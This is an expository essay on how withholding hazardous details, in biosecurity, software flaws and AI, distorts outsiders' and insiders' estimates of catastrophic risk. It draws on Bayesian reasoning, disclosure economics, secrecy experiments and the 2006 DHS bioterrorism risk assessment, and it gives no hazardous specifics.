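# How withholding hazardous details distorts estimates of catastrophic risk

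## What hazard secrecy is and why experts practise it

Hazard secrecy is the practice of withholding the details of a threat because they could help someone cause harm. Specialists in pathogens, software flaws and advanced AI all practise it, often for good reasons. But governments, funders and other researchers rely on these specialists to tell them how likely a catastrophe is, and a warning without its details is hard to check.

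David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, gave such a warning in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). An AI company had hired him the summer before to test a chatbot ahead of its release, and one evening the chatbot laid out a plan for a biological attack. Relman asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen's name and other specifics, for fear of inspiring an attack. He would not name the chatbot because he had a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Readers of the article therefore cannot tell whether the plan would have worked, only that a well-qualified scientist found it chilling. Three AI companies say in the article that the transcripts scientists shared with the newspaper held too little detail to let anyone cause harm.

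### Ideas, data and attention

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), who defined it in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The word "true" excludes rumours and errors, but the definition is still very broad. Bostrom's examples range from bomb blueprints to the endings of films, and he took no position on how often such harms outweigh the benefits of knowledge.

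He sorted the hazards partly by what one person conveys to another. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail. A well-prepared developer may need only the thought that a fission reaction could power a bomb, and a successful test by someone else shows that developer that the effort is worth making. An attention hazard can exist even when every fact is already public. Someone who wants to do harm faces a huge number of possible methods, most of them poor, and an expert who points to the best one saves them the search. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) cites a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying in public how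 easy they were to make.

Each kind of hazard calls for a different precaution. Cutting a sequence out of a paper removes a data hazard but leaves the idea in place. Attention hazards are the most awkward kind for anyone who estimates risk, because the estimate itself can be an attention hazard. Defenders can use a published ranking of threats, with probabilities and reasons, to decide what to work on, but attackers can also use it to decide where to look. Bostrom notes that as defenders get better at identifying their worst weaknesses, their conclusions become more useful to an adversary.

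Some researchers publish despite the risk of drawing attention to a hazard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much chatbots help people with little training in biology, describes its own result as a potential attention hazard. It justifies publication by arguing that concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to prepare for it.

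### Forms of withholding

Self-censorship is the hardest form of hazard secrecy to detect, because the researcher tells no one. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to keep the idea to himself. Another form, redaction, means publishing a document with chosen parts removed, as a US advisory board proposed in 2011 for two papers on bird flu.

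Some experts publish hazardous details only after a delay. A researcher who finds a software flaw will usually warn the maker first and publish once there has been time to fix it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. OpenAI borrowed the idea in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) report in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that holding it back was futile.

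In official classification, the state decides what to keep secret. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment of its creation, even when a private researcher creates it. But physicists practised secrecy before the state required it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) traces civilian scientific secrecy to the years before the Manhattan Project, and treats the Act as a possible model for sensitive AI research. In biology, the decision to withhold a result often falls to the scientists and journals involved, because US policy since 1985 has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*).

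Commercial secrecy, or withholding information because competitors could profit from it, can look the same as hazard secrecy from outside. Bostrom distinguishes an "enemy hazard", which strengthens someone who may attack, from an "intellectual property hazard", which weakens a firm's position against its rivals. In his interview, Relman withheld the pathogen's name to prevent an attack and the chatbot's name to honour a contract. Readers can tell the two motives apart only because he explained them.

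Experts often withhold details without explaining why, or from mixed motives. In 2013 a research team reported what it believed was a new type of botulinum toxin and obtained a journal's permission to withhold the gene sequence, on the ground that no antitoxin yet existed. Lewis and colleagues treat this as, at first glance, an attempt to act responsibly. Withholding the sequence also kept other laboratories from working on the toxin. They quote a later commentary in which the microbiologist Paul Keim called it unethical "to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". Their account does not show that the team had such motives, but an outsider could not have ruled them out.

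*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for information hazards can become a cover for selective secrecy. As a remedy, it proposes that a committee with at least one external expert sign a form for each restriction, stating who could misuse the material, how much harm is plausible, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, what level of disclosure applies, and when to reconsider. A firm with purely commercial reasons for secrecy would find it hard to identify a likely misuser or a plausible harm.

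### The case for secrecy

Scientists can publish a withheld result later, but they cannot make a published result secret again. This favours waiting whenever the danger is uncertain, and the danger may also grow after publication. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, give the smallpox genome as an example. When scientists put it online, no one had the technology to build an organism from a sequence. DNA synthesis has since become cheap, and the genome is still online. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that generate new scientific knowledge quickly, which could spread dangerous findings irreversibly on a larger scale.

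Publication might still be worth the risk if defenders made better use of it than attackers, as they often do in software. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a software maker can usually patch a flaw within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to. Biological threats can be harder to defend against. There is still no HIV vaccine after decades of work, and a paper that revealed how to make a comparable virus would give defenders little they could use. On Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, it would most help people with enough skill to apply the finding but not enough to have made it themselves.

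Bakerlee and Alexanian, whose guidance is for newcomers to biosecurity, add that knowing the specific threat may not change the defensive plan. Better indoor air, protective equipment and vaccine platforms that scientists can adapt quickly would help against a wide range of pathogens, including ones that nobody has described. They also doubt the common excuse that someone else will publish anyway. Someone probably will, but the delay can be long enough to be useful. Darwin, for example, thought of natural selection about twenty years before Wallace did.

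Then there is the problem of who decides. Suppose several scientists have made the same discovery independently, all of them mean well, and each weighs up whether publishing it would do more good than harm. Most conclude that it would not. One concludes that it would, and publishes, and the restraint of the others has achieved nothing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this its name and a simple model. Let the true value of publishing be *V*, which is negative if publication does net harm. Each of *N* scientists estimates *V* with an independent random error and publishes if the estimate comes out above zero. If *p* is the chance that any one of them wrongly gets a positive estimate, the chance that at least one does so is

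1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *V* is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, a scientist acting alone wrongly publishes about 16 per cent of the time. With four scientists the chance of publication is about 50 per cent, and with twenty-five it is about 99 per cent. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or biased, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether publication happens, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high.

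Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgment suggests. In one version of the model, each of four scientists should publish only if the benefit appears to be more than one standard deviation above zero. Alternatively, they could vote or defer to an institution. Pooling the evidence would be the obvious first step, but Bostrom and colleagues concede that when the dispute is about disclosure, sharing the evidence may be the act in dispute.

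The model assumes independent errors, but scientists who trained together and read the same journals tend to err together, which makes a lone optimist less likely. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that if one "backtests" their principle on history, it is not clear that the world would have been better off. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, and would presumably have kept quiet if he had deferred to colleagues with the same clearance. The forum reply *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* relies heavily on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the rest. The model's reasoning also implies too much secrecy when an author, an editor and a government can each block a paper, because the most pessimistic of them decides. The curse is a good reason to consult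 others before publishing, but it does not show that silence is the safe default in every arrangement.

Lewis and colleagues object to treating openness and secrecy as two ends of a scale. How hazardous a fact is depends on who might misuse it. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably know the easily discovered facts already, so publishing those facts mainly helps defenders, but if the attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them might never discover even an easy fact on their own. Both openness and secrecy can also backfire. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that the weapons were useful and started a programme. A late attempt to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Lewis and colleagues advise looking for the form of disclosure that gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad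 ones, which may mean telling only some people.

In *Anonymous answers*, a biosecurity series from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, some experts want more open discussion of threats, while others stress careful handling. Bakerlee and Alexanian favour caution, but they agree that their norms are "awful" for the field's understanding of its own subject.

### Estimates that nobody can score

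An estimate of catastrophic risk gives the probability that an event of a given severity will happen within a given period, for instance that a deliberate release of a pathogen will kill a million people before 2050. Analysts can make one by estimating how many groups want to carry out such an attack, how many of those could obtain the pathogen, how often an attempt would succeed, and how well the defences would hold. Weak evidence for any of these makes the whole estimate less reliable.

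Ordinary forecasts have a simpler test, calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Catastrophes are too rare for this test. The New York Times counts a few dozen fairly small biological attacks worldwide since 1970, and no major catastrophe. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent, the probability of 56 years without one is about 57 per cent under the first estimate and about 95 per cent under the second. The record therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of less than two, although the estimates differ by a factor of ten. This calculation also assumes that the risk has stayed constant, but dozens of experts told the newspaper that recent technology, including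 AI, has raised it.

Bostrom recounts that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at one point in the Cuban missile crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even", and that John von Neumann, an architect of early US nuclear strategy, reportedly thought such a war absolutely certain. Both men had seen evidence that the public had not. No war came, but Kennedy may still have been perfectly calibrated, because an event with a one-in-three chance fails to happen two times out of three. Von Neumann's prediction had no deadline, so the absence of war so far doesn't refute it.

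Without a track record, such an estimate has to be judged by its reasons, which hazard secrecy hides. Testing the parts separately would help, but that is restricted too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers measuring whether AI helps people make biological weapons often have to substitute harmless laboratory tasks, because a realistic study could break the law or produce hazardous results. Much of the other relevant data is classified. The report says that this gap adds to an already substantial uncertainty about the size of the risk. Lewis and colleagues hold that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, but also that information which clarifies the hazard is very valuable. Both positions are sensible, but caution can keep that information secret and so preserve the uncertainty that justifies the secrecy.

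Secrecy can distort the estimates of both outsiders and insiders. Outsiders must decide how far to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it, and they may believe it too much or too little. Crawford and colleagues observe that even the reasons for secrecy may be considered hazardous, so that a newcomer cannot learn why a subject is off limits. Insiders have the evidence, but fewer people can tell them if they have misread it. The botulinum team, for example, believed that existing antitoxins would not neutralise its toxin. Other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism and found in their own tests that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it.

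## What outsiders can infer from a warning without details

An outsider can learn something from a warning even when the evidence stays hidden, because experts presumably warn more often about real threats than about false ones. The stronger this tendency, the more a warning should raise the outsider's estimate of the risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate the increase.

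### A worked example

The rule is simplest with odds in place of probabilities. A probability of 2 per cent is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In an invented example, a panel of experts announces that a certain kind of attack has become feasible but declines to explain how. Before the announcement, an outsider thought the claim had a 2 per cent chance of being true. The panel would issue this warning 90 per cent of the time if the threat were real, and 20 per cent of the time if it were not, because experts sometimes misread data or err on the side of caution. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90/20, or 4.5. The warning raises the outsider's odds from 1:49 to 4.5:49, a probability of about 8 per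 cent.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such claims, 20 are true, and the panel warns about 18 of them. The other 980 are false, and the panel warns about 196 of those. So 18 of its 214 warnings are correct, or about 8 per cent. The share is this low, even though the panel catches nine real threats in ten, because real threats are so rare in this example that false alarms far outnumber correct warnings.

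If the panel issues warnings for 60 per cent of unreal threats, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.5 and the outsider's estimate reaches only 3 per cent. If the panel instead lets independent reviewers check its evidence, a real threat might still produce a warning that passes the check 90 per cent of the time, but an unreal one only 2 per cent of the time. The ratio would then be 45, and the estimate would rise to about 48 per cent. All of this gain comes from removing false alarms, since the check uncovers no extra threats. By comparison, a panel that caught every real threat but kept its 20 per cent false-alarm rate would raise the estimate only from 8 per cent to 9.

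An outsider rarely knows the false-alarm rate. Someone who thinks rates of 20 per cent and 60 per cent are equally likely should use the average, 40 per cent, which gives an estimate of a little over 4 per cent. Two outsiders who trust the panel to different degrees can therefore hear the same warning, reason correctly, and reach very different estimates.

The number of warnings is also hard to interpret. If a second panel with the same error rates examines separate evidence and also warns, the odds rise by another factor of 4.5 and the probability reaches 29 per cent. If the second panel only repeats what the first told it, the probability should stay at 8 per cent. When the evidence is hidden, an outsider may be unable to tell whether five worried experts each have separate evidence or all rely on the same evidence.

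An outsider who assigns a probability of 8 per cent to each of the panel's 214 warnings is well calibrated, since about 8 per cent of them are correct. But the outsider cannot tell the 18 correct warnings from the 196 false ones, and so has to treat them all alike. Hazard secrecy imposes this loss even when everyone is honest and calculates correctly. An outsider who assumes the wrong error rates will also be miscalibrated. Experience may not correct those assumptions, because when officials take precautions and no attack follows, the public cannot easily tell whether the precautions worked or there was never anything to prevent.

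### When silence stops being reassuring

Suppose nobody has issued a warning or published evidence of a threat. In a field where researchers publish openly, this absence makes the threat less likely to be real. Say researchers would publish evidence of a real threat 90 per cent of the time, and convincing but mistaken evidence of an unreal one 2 per cent of the time. The chance of finding no published evidence is then 10 per cent if the threat is real and 98 per cent if it is not. An outsider who initially put the probability of the threat at 2 per cent would lower it to about 0.2 per cent.

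Under hazard secrecy, experts who find a real threat mostly keep it to themselves. If they publish only 10 per cent of the time, an outsider has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing published when the threat is real, and a 98 per cent chance when it is not. Finding nothing therefore lowers the outsider's estimate of the chance that the threat is real only slightly, from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent.

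When people withhold hazardous details, outsiders can no longer argue that if the danger were real, someone would have shown it by now. This makes it harder to dismiss sound warnings unfairly, but it also makes unfounded ones harder to dismiss, because the people who make them can explain the missing evidence in the same way.

### Why silence normally counts against the silent

Economists who study what firms tell investors and customers initially treated silence as a bad sign. The "unraveling" argument, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) traces to Paul Milgrom (1981), implies that a firm with anything good to report will report it. Sanford Grossman (1981) reached the same result independently.

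In a simple model, sellers have goods spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each seller knows the quality of their goods, can prove it at no cost, and receives a price equal to the quality that buyers expect. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect 50. Sellers with goods above 50 would get a higher price by proving it, so they do. The remaining silent sellers' goods now average 25, which gives everyone above 25 a reason to speak up, then everyone above 12.5, and so on. Eventually only the worst seller has nothing to gain from proof, and buyers who follow this reasoning assume that a silent seller has the worst goods.

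The same reasoning applies to experts, with the strength of their evidence in place of the quality of a seller's goods. An expert who wants people to believe in a threat, and who could prove it without any downside but doesn't, probably has weak evidence. The inference depends on what the silent party wants people to think. Customers should suspect danger when a manufacturer hides its safety tests, because the manufacturer wants its product to look safe. Someone raising an alarm wants the danger to look real, so listeners should suspect that any evidence that person hides is weak.

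The argument assumes that the sender has evidence and that the audience knows this. It also assumes that showing the evidence has no downside, that the sender can withhold evidence but not fake it, and that both sides read it the same way. The sender must also know what kind of response the audience will make. Hazardous details plainly violate the assumption that disclosure has no downside, and secrecy about them often makes the audience less sure what evidence the sender has.

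Robert Verrecchia (1983) analyzed disclosure that is costly, for instance because competitors learn from it. If proof costs 10 in the example above, a seller with goods of quality 20 gets 10 after paying for the proof and also gets 10 by staying silent, because the goods of silent sellers range from 0 to 20 and average 10. Only sellers with goods above 20 disclose. Silence still lowers buyers' estimates of quality, but by less than before. Once the cost reaches 50, nobody discloses and silence carries no information.

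Verrecchia's cost is the same for every seller, so sellers with the best goods disclose first. For hazardous evidence, the cost is the harm that publication does, which usually grows with the quality of the evidence. A vague indication that an attack might be possible gives an attacker little, whereas a tested method would convince any sceptic and also do the most harm. Suppose that evidence above 60 is too dangerous to publish and weaker evidence is safe to publish. By the same reasoning as before, experts with evidence between about 49 and 60 publish it. Everyone else stays quiet, so the silent group contains both the weakest cases and the strongest, and outsiders can do no better than assign all of them the group's average, about 49.

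A separate problem is that outsiders may not know whether someone has any evidence to withhold. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold even information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. In his model, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information to give. If half of the sellers in the example know nothing about their own goods, those who know that their quality is below about 41 can keep quiet and pass for ignorant. Hazard secrecy instead helps uninformed people pass for informed, because responsible experts who cannot show their evidence make it easier for someone with only a hunch to claim to have evidence.

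*Silence is Safest* deals with senders who may prefer to say nothing because they are uncertain of their audience's preferences. By contrast, an expert deciding whether to publish the details of a threat knows that they would reach both defenders and attackers, who want opposite things. Such an expert could have excellent evidence and strongly want to be believed, but still keep silent.

### Talk that nobody can verify

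*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theories of direct communication into two approaches. In models of verifiable disclosure, like Grossman's and Milgrom's, people can withhold information but cannot lie. In models of "cheap talk", they can say anything without a direct penalty. Hazard secrecy pushes experts away from verifiable disclosure and towards cheap talk, because they can describe their evidence but cannot show it.

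Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a well-informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from those of the person who has to act. They found that the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. To see why, suppose a threat's severity is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. A government wants to respond in exact proportion, but its expert adviser wants a response 10 points stronger, perhaps from a sincere belief that governments are complacent.

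Exact figures from this expert would be uninformative, because the government would subtract 10 and the expert would anticipate this and add more. But the expert can still credibly report whether the severity is "minor" (below 30) or "serious" (above 30). The government then responds at the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. At a severity of exactly 30, the expert would like a response of 40, which is equally far from both. Below 30 the expert prefers the response to "minor", and above 30 the response to "serious", so the expert has no reason to misreport.

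If the expert wants only 2 points more than the government, the expert can convey up to five categories by the same calculation. With a gap of 25 points or more, nothing the expert says carries information. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that talk can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the expert can convey everything when the two sides' interests are identical and nothing when they are directly opposed.

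The ranges are also unequal. In the example, "serious" covers 70 points and "minor" only 30, so an expert inclined towards alarm conveys least about the worst threats. A reluctant expert conveys most about them. Suppose the adviser is a company whose product the government might restrict, and the company wants a response 10 points weaker than the government does. The boundary moves up to 70, so "serious" means between 70 and 100. This is the formal version of the common-sense rule that an admission against interest deserves extra weight.

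The model assumes that the government knows which way the expert leans and by how much. An outsider may know neither, and a company may gain from a frightening claim about its product if the claim also makes the product look powerful. But scientists lose their colleagues' respect if they are caught exaggerating, so most experts fall somewhere between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats as the extremes of a continuum. The deterrent is stronger when someone will eventually see the evidence, so a claim whose evidence will stay secret for fifty years is closer to cheap talk than one that the expert must document by next spring.

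### Experiments on the secrecy heuristic

Real audiences may reason more simply than the audiences in all these models, who think carefully about why someone might be silent. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) proposed that people take secrecy itself as a sign of quality, and tested the idea in three experiments about US foreign policy.

In one experiment, people made recommendations about foreign political candidates and gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In another, the researchers used two real government papers from 1995, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council, that disagreed on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. They randomly chose which paper to present as formerly classified. According to the researchers' account, quoted in *Secret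 Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013), most people thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned, whichever one it was. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) gives average ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, on a scale from 1 to 11.

The remaining experiment used a single 1978 memo by members of the National Security Council about selling jets to Taiwan. The researchers told some participants that the memo had been secret until recently, and others that it had always been public. Those who believed it had been secret rated it as more useful, important and accurate. They also judged the council's decisions based on it more favorably. People who rated the information highly tended to rate the decisions highly too (Richey reports a correlation of 0.41, with a p-value of 0.003). If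 the researchers used the standard test, those figures correspond to a sample of only about fifty people.

The effect in the ratings is real but modest, about half a point on an eleven-point scale. It is also not clear that the participants made a mistake. Travers and colleagues accept that secret information is sometimes better, particularly in strategic settings. In the comments on Richey's post, a reader signing as Dick Heuer asked for evidence that people who trust a classified report over a newspaper are usually wrong. Commenters on Schneier's post added that officials may write more frankly in private and can draw on sources that a public paper must leave out. These are good reasons to trust a secret document before reading it, but weaker ones after reading the text, as participants in these experiments could. In The New York Times, the researchers maintained that people inflate the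 value of information "simply because it is secret".

The label may matter more to someone who hears a warning without details than it did to these participants, who could read the whole document, but the experiments did not test that. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of them. In a related paper, *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, John, Barasz and Norton (2016) concluded that people think badly of those who withhold facts about themselves, but a 2024 replication by other researchers failed.

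### When secrecy breeds suspicion

Larger experiments have found that visible secrecy can also lower trust. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021) studied beliefs about TWA Flight 800, which exploded in 1996 soon after leaving New York. Official investigators attributed the crash to a fuel tank explosion, but in a popular conspiracy theory, a US Navy missile brought the plane down. Some participants read three government documents supporting the official account. Others read the same text with black boxes added over blank space, so that words seemed to be missing. A control group read old recipes. The team measured how many people in each group leaned towards the conspiracy theory.

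| | Recipes | Full documents | Documents with black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study (2,524 people, no reason given for the boxes) | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| Second study (2,515 people, security reason given) | 29% | 20% | 24% |

The redaction boxes removed most of the reassurance in the first study and roughly half of it in the second. They did not make people more suspicious than the control group, so this evidence suggests that a government would not do better by publishing nothing than by publishing a redacted document. Nyhan and colleagues expected people prone to conspiracy theories to react most strongly, but found no consistent difference.

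The second study comes closest to hazard secrecy, because participants read that releasing the missing passages would endanger aviation safety and national security. They were still more suspicious than people who saw the full documents. The gap was smaller than in the first study, but the two studies used different participants more than a year apart, so giving a reason may or may not have reduced suspicion.

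The reason for secrecy seems to matter. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports a survey experiment that varied a government's justification for negotiating in secret. People generally disliked the secrecy, but they accepted it more readily when it protected sensitive information or made agreement more likely, and less readily when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. This may explain part of the contrast with Travers and colleagues. In the Flight 800 studies, the government was a suspect and had an obvious motive to hide things. The National Security Council of 1978 was keeping a memo for its own use, which suggests the memo was worth having.

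*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments on nationally representative samples to argue that remarks by unnamed officials can raise public support for military action, because people infer that the action is succeeding. Outsiders can check almost nothing in a partial disclosure like this.

Audiences also differ in how they react to claims of suppression. *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) summarises studies by Victoria Parker and colleagues in which 1,000 Americans read headlines about COVID-19, some of which presented the information as suppressed by people in power. Liberals believed these versions less than neutral ones, while conservatives believed both about equally. When asked what censorship meant, liberals tended to think that the censored claim was false or harmful, while conservatives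 tended to think it was valuable. The headlines all made claims that appeal more to conservatives, so the result may reflect trust in those particular claims more than a lasting difference between the two groups.

### Which way the error runs

Outsiders give a warning too much weight when they overestimate its likelihood ratio, and too little when they underestimate it. If the invented panel raises false alarms 60 per cent of the time and the public assumes 20, the public will put the probability at 8 per cent instead of 3. If the true rate is 20 per cent and the public assumes 60, it will put the probability at 3 per cent instead of 8.

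People are likely to believe a warning too much when they treat its secrecy as a mark of quality, or when they count several experts who rely on the same hidden evidence as separate witnesses. They may also overlook an expert's interest in raising alarm. They are likely to believe a warning too little when they apply the unravelling argument where it does not hold, and conclude that an expert who discloses no evidence has none. A history of warnings with no visible catastrophe also makes people more sceptical, as does any suspicion that the secrecy protects the person keeping the secret. Different parts of the public can make these two errors at the same time, and neither group can easily show the other that it is wrong.

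Some of the error in outsiders' estimates is random. Intelligence services commonly grade a raw report twice, once for the reliability of its source and once for the credibility of its content. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, found that analysts who judged the same item twice were less consistent when the grades conflicted, for instance when a reliable source reported something improbable. Outsiders face the same combination when a respected scientist warns of an unprecedented catastrophe.

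Outsiders could correct their assumptions if they knew how often similar warnings had been sound in the past. They can learn this only from cases where the evidence eventually came out, as it did for the botulinum toxin reported in 2013. They can infer little about a whole field's false-alarm rate from one such case, and they cannot count warnings whose evidence remains secret.

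## How secrecy weakens error correction among experts

Insiders can see the evidence behind a warning, but they can misread it, miscalculate or trust one another too much. In an open field, strangers find many such errors after publication, when another laboratory repeats an experiment or a student tries to reproduce a calculation and gets a different number. In a secret field, only the few people with access can check the work, and many of them are colleagues of whoever made the mistake.

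### How a closed circle keeps its mistakes

The number of readers matters a great deal when a mistake is hard to spot. If each reader independently has a 5 per cent chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 23 per cent with five readers and 99 per cent with a hundred. The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse, in which a larger group makes it more likely that someone will commit an error.

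Organisations that handle secrets also divide them into compartments, so that people see only what they need for their own task. Someone may then hold evidence against a claim without hearing the claim. The US belief in a Soviet "missile gap" in the late 1950s, for example, outlasted reconnaissance evidence that few officials could see. One biosecurity expert gave 80,000 Hours the example of companies that make DNA to order. Their staff have to judge whether an order could be dangerous, but the government tells them only some of its sequences of concern. A screener could therefore fill an order that an official would have stopped, and screeners cannot point out mistakes in the government's hidden list.

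People who can't see the withheld details have to rely on those who can. A newcomer who hears that twenty experienced colleagues take a threat seriously may reasonably adopt their view, and the next newcomer then hears of twenty-one. If only two of the twenty examined the evidence and the rest trusted them, all twenty-one opinions rest on two readings of it. The same thing can happen with published research, since scientists often cite papers they haven't checked, but there a doubter can go back to the source.

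A record of past forecasts would expose some of these errors, even in a closed group. But US intelligence agencies do not systematically assess the accuracy of their estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. They argue that the agencies could and should do so, though many scholars and officials consider it impossible or unwise. The lack of a record may also hurt the agencies, because critics judge them by a handful of famous failures and nobody can say how typical those were.

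### Counting independent opinions

A standard formula in statistics gives the cost of shared error. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter), and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

With *m* fully independent experts, the variance of the average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the group is worth:

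effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Twenty experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent experts. At a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about seven. Recruiting more people of the same kind soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent experts can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, so even a thousand experts at a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two.

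A twenty-first insider would raise the first group's effective number only from 1.905 to 1.909. One equally accurate outsider with independent errors would raise it to about 2.9, if whoever combines the opinions gives the outsider enough weight. A simple average of all twenty-one opinions would give the outsider too little weight, and the effective number would be only 2.1.

The correlation in the formula is between the experts' errors, not their opinions. Experts who agree because they are all right have no shared errors, but to an outsider their agreement looks the same as agreement based on a shared mistake. Measuring the correlation requires knowing the right answers, and almost nobody knows them for catastrophic risks.

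The formula also leaves out bias from who joins the field. People who already fear a threat are more likely to work on it, and secret evidence can't persuade sceptics to join because they can't see it beforehand. Suppose that people's estimates scatter around the truth in a bell curve, and only the more worried half join. The members' average will then be too high by about 0.8 standard deviations, however many members there are. People may also worry because they know more. Most fields attract those who think their subject important, but in an open field, the people who stayed out can dispute its conclusions.

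### The 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a secret report that ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths terrorists might cause with them. A presidential directive required such assessments every two years to guide biodefence spending. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, to do the work, and then asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. The council's final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), is an unusually detailed public record of what outsiders found in a secret risk estimate.

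Its technical chapter, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, explains how the model worked. Battelle divided an attack into 17 stages, from how often a group would make attempts to whether the authorities would detect a release. Experts gave a probability for each possible outcome at each stage. For every path through the stages, a computer multiplied the probabilities together and then by the expected deaths. It then added up the results for each agent. One agent had 192,928 paths. A typical path had a probability of around one in ten billion and led to tens of thousands of deaths or more. The computer repeated the calculation 500 times with different probabilities to reflect the experts' uncertainty.

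The review committee had thirteen members and began with two days of briefings in August 2006. Its first report, the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007), was fairly mild. The committee worried that the model did not account for terrorists adapting, and that officials could not easily use it to compare policies. But it thought DHS had mostly followed accepted practice from fields such as nuclear safety, and encouraged the department to build on its work. The committee had not yet received the assessment itself, but believed the briefings described the method in enough detail.

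The committee's final verdict was much harsher. Five members summarised it in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). The committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk, and thought DHS should not base later assessments on it.

One error was in the formula for repeated attacks. Suppose a group has carried out one successful attack, and each further attempt succeeds with probability λ until authorities stop the group. The expected number of attacks is then 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ). The assessment instead used 1 + λ/(1 + λ)². On a visit to Battelle in October 2006, committee members pointed out that this had to be wrong, because a group that nobody could stop (λ = 1) would carry out only 1.25 attacks on average. Battelle then supplied another formula, 1 + λ/(1 − λ)², which was also wrong. For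 λ = 0.9, the right answer is 10 attacks, but the first formula gives 1.25 and the second gives 91.

The committee chose 0.9 as an illustration and did not claim that the assessment used it. If λ is 0.1, the right answer is 1.11 and the original formula gives 1.08, so the mistake would hardly matter. In a rebuttal of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) maintained that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real, and that it had not affected the results. Still, the faulty formula remained in a document meant to guide national spending, although anyone comfortable with school algebra could have found the fault by trying λ = 1.

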